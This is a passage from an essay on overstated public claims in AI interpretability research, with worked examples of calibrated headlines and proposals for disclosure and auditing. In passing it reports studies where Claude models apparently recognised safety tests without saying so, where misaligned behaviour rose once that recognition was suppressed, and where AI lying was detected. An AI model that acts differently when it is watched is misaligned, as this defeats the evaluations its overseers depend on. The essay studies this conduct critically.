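
An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the claims and did most of the scoring, while people defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then scored all the claims independently. All seven gave the wording the same score in only 34% of cases, and their overall agreement on wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the researchers' threshold of 0.6. When Opus 4.5 scored the claims a second time, from a fixed prompt, it found overstatement in 41.9% of them. These models have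 learned from much of the same literature, so they may share mistakes that a measure of agreement can't detect.

The rules were also strict. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper said elsewhere that other circuits might exist. Without 12 claims that depended only on conventions like these, the rate fell to 47%.

The paper is inconsistent about its own key word, "encodes". Its scoring rules put the word on the highest rung, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Someone who used a probe and followed the checklist could therefore write a sentence that the scoring rules would count as two rungs too high. If specialists in causal language can't settle what "encodes" implies, newspaper readers are unlikely to work it out. Verbs that describe what the researchers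 did, such as "predicted", "removed" or "changed", are safer.

Joshi and colleagues set out to measure how easily an outsider could misread a claim, and even a rough figure of 40–55% is informative for that purpose. They warn against treating the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One of their examples is a very strongly worded paper whose results several groups have replicated. Studies of health news found that much of the exaggeration was already in the press release, and in interpretability some of it may already be in the paper.

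### Proposals to disclose and audit

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) call on researchers to state what must be true for their evidence to support their explanation over its rivals. In every paper, researchers would say whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Economists already do something like this when they estimate, say, the effect of a training scheme on wages.

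One such assumption is that an intervention doesn't switch on a pathway the network doesn't normally use. This assumption failed in the earlier example of the penalty for changes of address. If the researcher had stated it, readers would have known what to check.

Lin and Liu looked at ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five of the ten treated a good score on some test as support for a causal claim without explaining why. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one in the main text. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could also mean that the coding rules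 were unclear.

Disclosure could become a formality. Lin and Liu provide templates for researchers to copy into their papers, and readers may learn little about the experiment from a copied paragraph. Researchers who have to test only one assumption can also choose the one most likely to hold.

A pragmatist might object that none of this is necessary if a method works. If a monitor catches 95% of a bank's invented figures, the bank can use it without any theory of why it works. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one task predicts success on another only if the first task rules out explanations that would fail on the second. DeepMind's team recognizes this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The two views lead to different requirements for public claims. A company that advertises a monitor should report its error rates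 and the data it was tested on, while a company that advertises an explanation is making a causal claim and should support it with causal evidence.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare the results directly. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers could post replications, failures and criticisms at any time. The platform would also record which experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on, so that when one fails, readers could see which other claims are in doubt.

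One precedent for calibrated public claims is GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. A version for interpretability might give a high grade to a circuit that separate teams had found with different tools, and a low one to a feature whose name comes only from the text that activates it most strongly.

They acknowledge that a study could pass a checklist and appear rigorous when it isn't, and they say that nobody should trust such a system until researchers have tested and refined it. It would also depend on volunteers. Access is another difficulty, because outsiders can repeat an experiment on an open model, but many of the claims that reach the public concern Claude and other models whose internals only their developers can examine.

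### Six things to name

An audit may take months, and most people will never read it, so a public claim has to include its own limits. It should name six things, which the bank could fill in like this:

| A claim should name | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| The model | The credit-scoring network in use since March |
| The inputs covered | 1,000 refused applications from salaried people |
| The share of behaviour explained | Weakening the pattern reversed 400 of the 1,000 refusals |
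| The intervention | Analysts reduced the pattern to its average strength and reran each application |
| The rival explanations tested | Random changes of the same size reversed 30 refusals; nobody tested other patterns that might do the same |
| What the result does not license | Any conclusion about self-employed applicants, or about whether the refusals were justified |

The share of behaviour explained is easy to omit or misread. It could mean the proportion of prompts on which a method worked, of neurons that people could label, or of decisions that changed after an intervention. Cammarata's 99% and Anthropic's one prompt in four measure different things, and readers will learn very little from either figure unless they know what it is a share of. Researchers who have no figure should say so.

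Researchers who did not intervene on the model should also say so. They could write, "We observed this pattern but did not change it," so that readers know the evidence is only correlational.

DeepMind's team suggests testing an explanation by using it to predict something new. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives people could look for the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. If the bank's analysts are right about insecure work, they should be able to name an edit to an application that will reverse a refusal, and then try it. A customer could follow that test without knowing what an activation is.

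### Three headlines at full length

A headline has no room for six items, but the first paragraph of a news story does. VentureBeat's headline about Anthropic's circuit research said that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". A calibrated version of the claim about planning would be:

> Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Researchers found signs of this in about half the poems they studied. In one couplet, the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. This is evidence against the idea that the model looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The researchers' method gives a satisfying explanation for about one prompt in four. The result does not show that the model plans in every kind of writing, or that it hides its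 plans.

The headline could then be "Claude chose its rhyme before writing the line, researchers find". The claim about lying comes from different experiments and needs its own paragraph.

For readouts, the strong wording can come from the researchers. The abstract of the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues refers to "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". A newspaper might shorten this to "Claude secretly knows when it's being tested". At full length, the claim would be:

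> Anthropic has a tool that turns the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into sentences. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of transcripts produced sentences suggesting that the model suspected it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected this. Anthropic did not directly train the tool to be accurate, and only about a quarter of its statements about details are correct, though it does better on general themes. The signs of suspicion tended to weaken when researchers made the tests more realistic, but this could also happen if the tool was responding to artificial-looking prompts. The sentences alone do not show that the model knew it was in a test.

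A reporter could follow up by asking whether the researchers had changed the signal and seen the model behave differently, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

The third headline, "Nobody knows how AI works", claims too little. A fuller version would be:

> Nobody can fully explain how Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces its answers, but its developer knows how it trained the model, and can test it and change its activations. In safety tests before release, the model showed no misaligned behaviour. Researchers suspected that it was recognising the tests, so they subtracted an activation pattern linked to that recognition, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The experiment shows that the pattern affected the results of these tests, but not how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

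This version should also mention any check for side effects. According to DeepMind's team, a core difficulty is showing that such a change removes the recognition of tests and doesn't simply disturb the model in some other way. The team is less careful in its own summary, which describes Sonnet 4.5 as "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". Steering can show that a pattern affects a model's choices, but "deliberately" is a claim about intention.

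Each of these paragraphs runs to around 100 words. They are duller than the originals, and some editors would reject them for that reason.

### Do caveats cost coverage or credibility?

The studies of health news, including the randomised trial by Adams and colleagues, found no measurable loss of coverage when claims were careful, though a press officer may fear one. AI companies could run a similar trial with their own announcements, but none appears to have done so.

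*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether disclosing uncertainty makes claims less credible. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than figures.

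This favours "the method worked on about one prompt in four" over "the method has limitations". The numerical version also tells readers more.

Later work is mostly reassuring too. *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages about Covid-19 vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that included risks and uncertainties. Overall, people found the balanced messages at least as trustworthy, and those who began with neutral or negative views found them more trustworthy than the persuasive ones. Companies that want to persuade sceptics about interpretability may therefore gain the most from being candid.

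*A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that stating a range of error generally did not harm credibility, but reporting that scientists disagreed often did. A fair story about the neurons Cammarata studied has to report disagreement, so it may lose some readers' confidence even if it is well written.

None of these studies concerned claims about the inside of an AI model, and people may react differently to a subject they know less about. A caveat that lowers readers' trust can also improve their judgement, if they trusted a readout more than it deserved.

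### Who would have to act

Laboratories have the most influence, because nobody else can supply figures such as the share of prompts on which a method worked. Anthropic left that share out of its general summary of the circuit research, though it could have added it in one sentence. Laboratories could include the six items in every summary, including their reports on why a model misbehaved.

A university press officer can at least ask a scientist whether a headline goes too far, but in an AI company, the researchers and the press office share an employer that wants to sell the model. An outside reader who sees both the paper and the announcement before publication would help, although companies may not want to share unreleased results. Without such a reader, the press office could adopt a rule that no announcement uses a stronger verb than the paper's results section, but this would not catch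 exaggeration in the paper itself.

Journalists can use the six items as interview questions. The most productive may be "What did you change, and what happened?", because the answer shows whether the researchers intervened at all. Journalists working from another outlet's summary should keep its attributions and check the original source for anything they put in a headline. Editors matter as much as reporters, since the reporters who covered Anthropic's circuit research included serious caveats in their articles.

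Calibration is hardest for expert witnesses, because a court usually wants to know about one decision. If the refused applicant sues the bank, evidence that a pattern affects 40% of refusals doesn't show that it affected hers. The expert should rerun her application, report what changed, and say which other changes would have had the same effect. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a judge to be satisfied that an expert has applied reliable methods reliably to the facts of the case. The official note to the rule's 2023 amendment says that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective. Naming a feature is partly subjective, so an expert who testifies that the network "considered her work insecure" should be ready to explain who chose those words and what text they were looking at.
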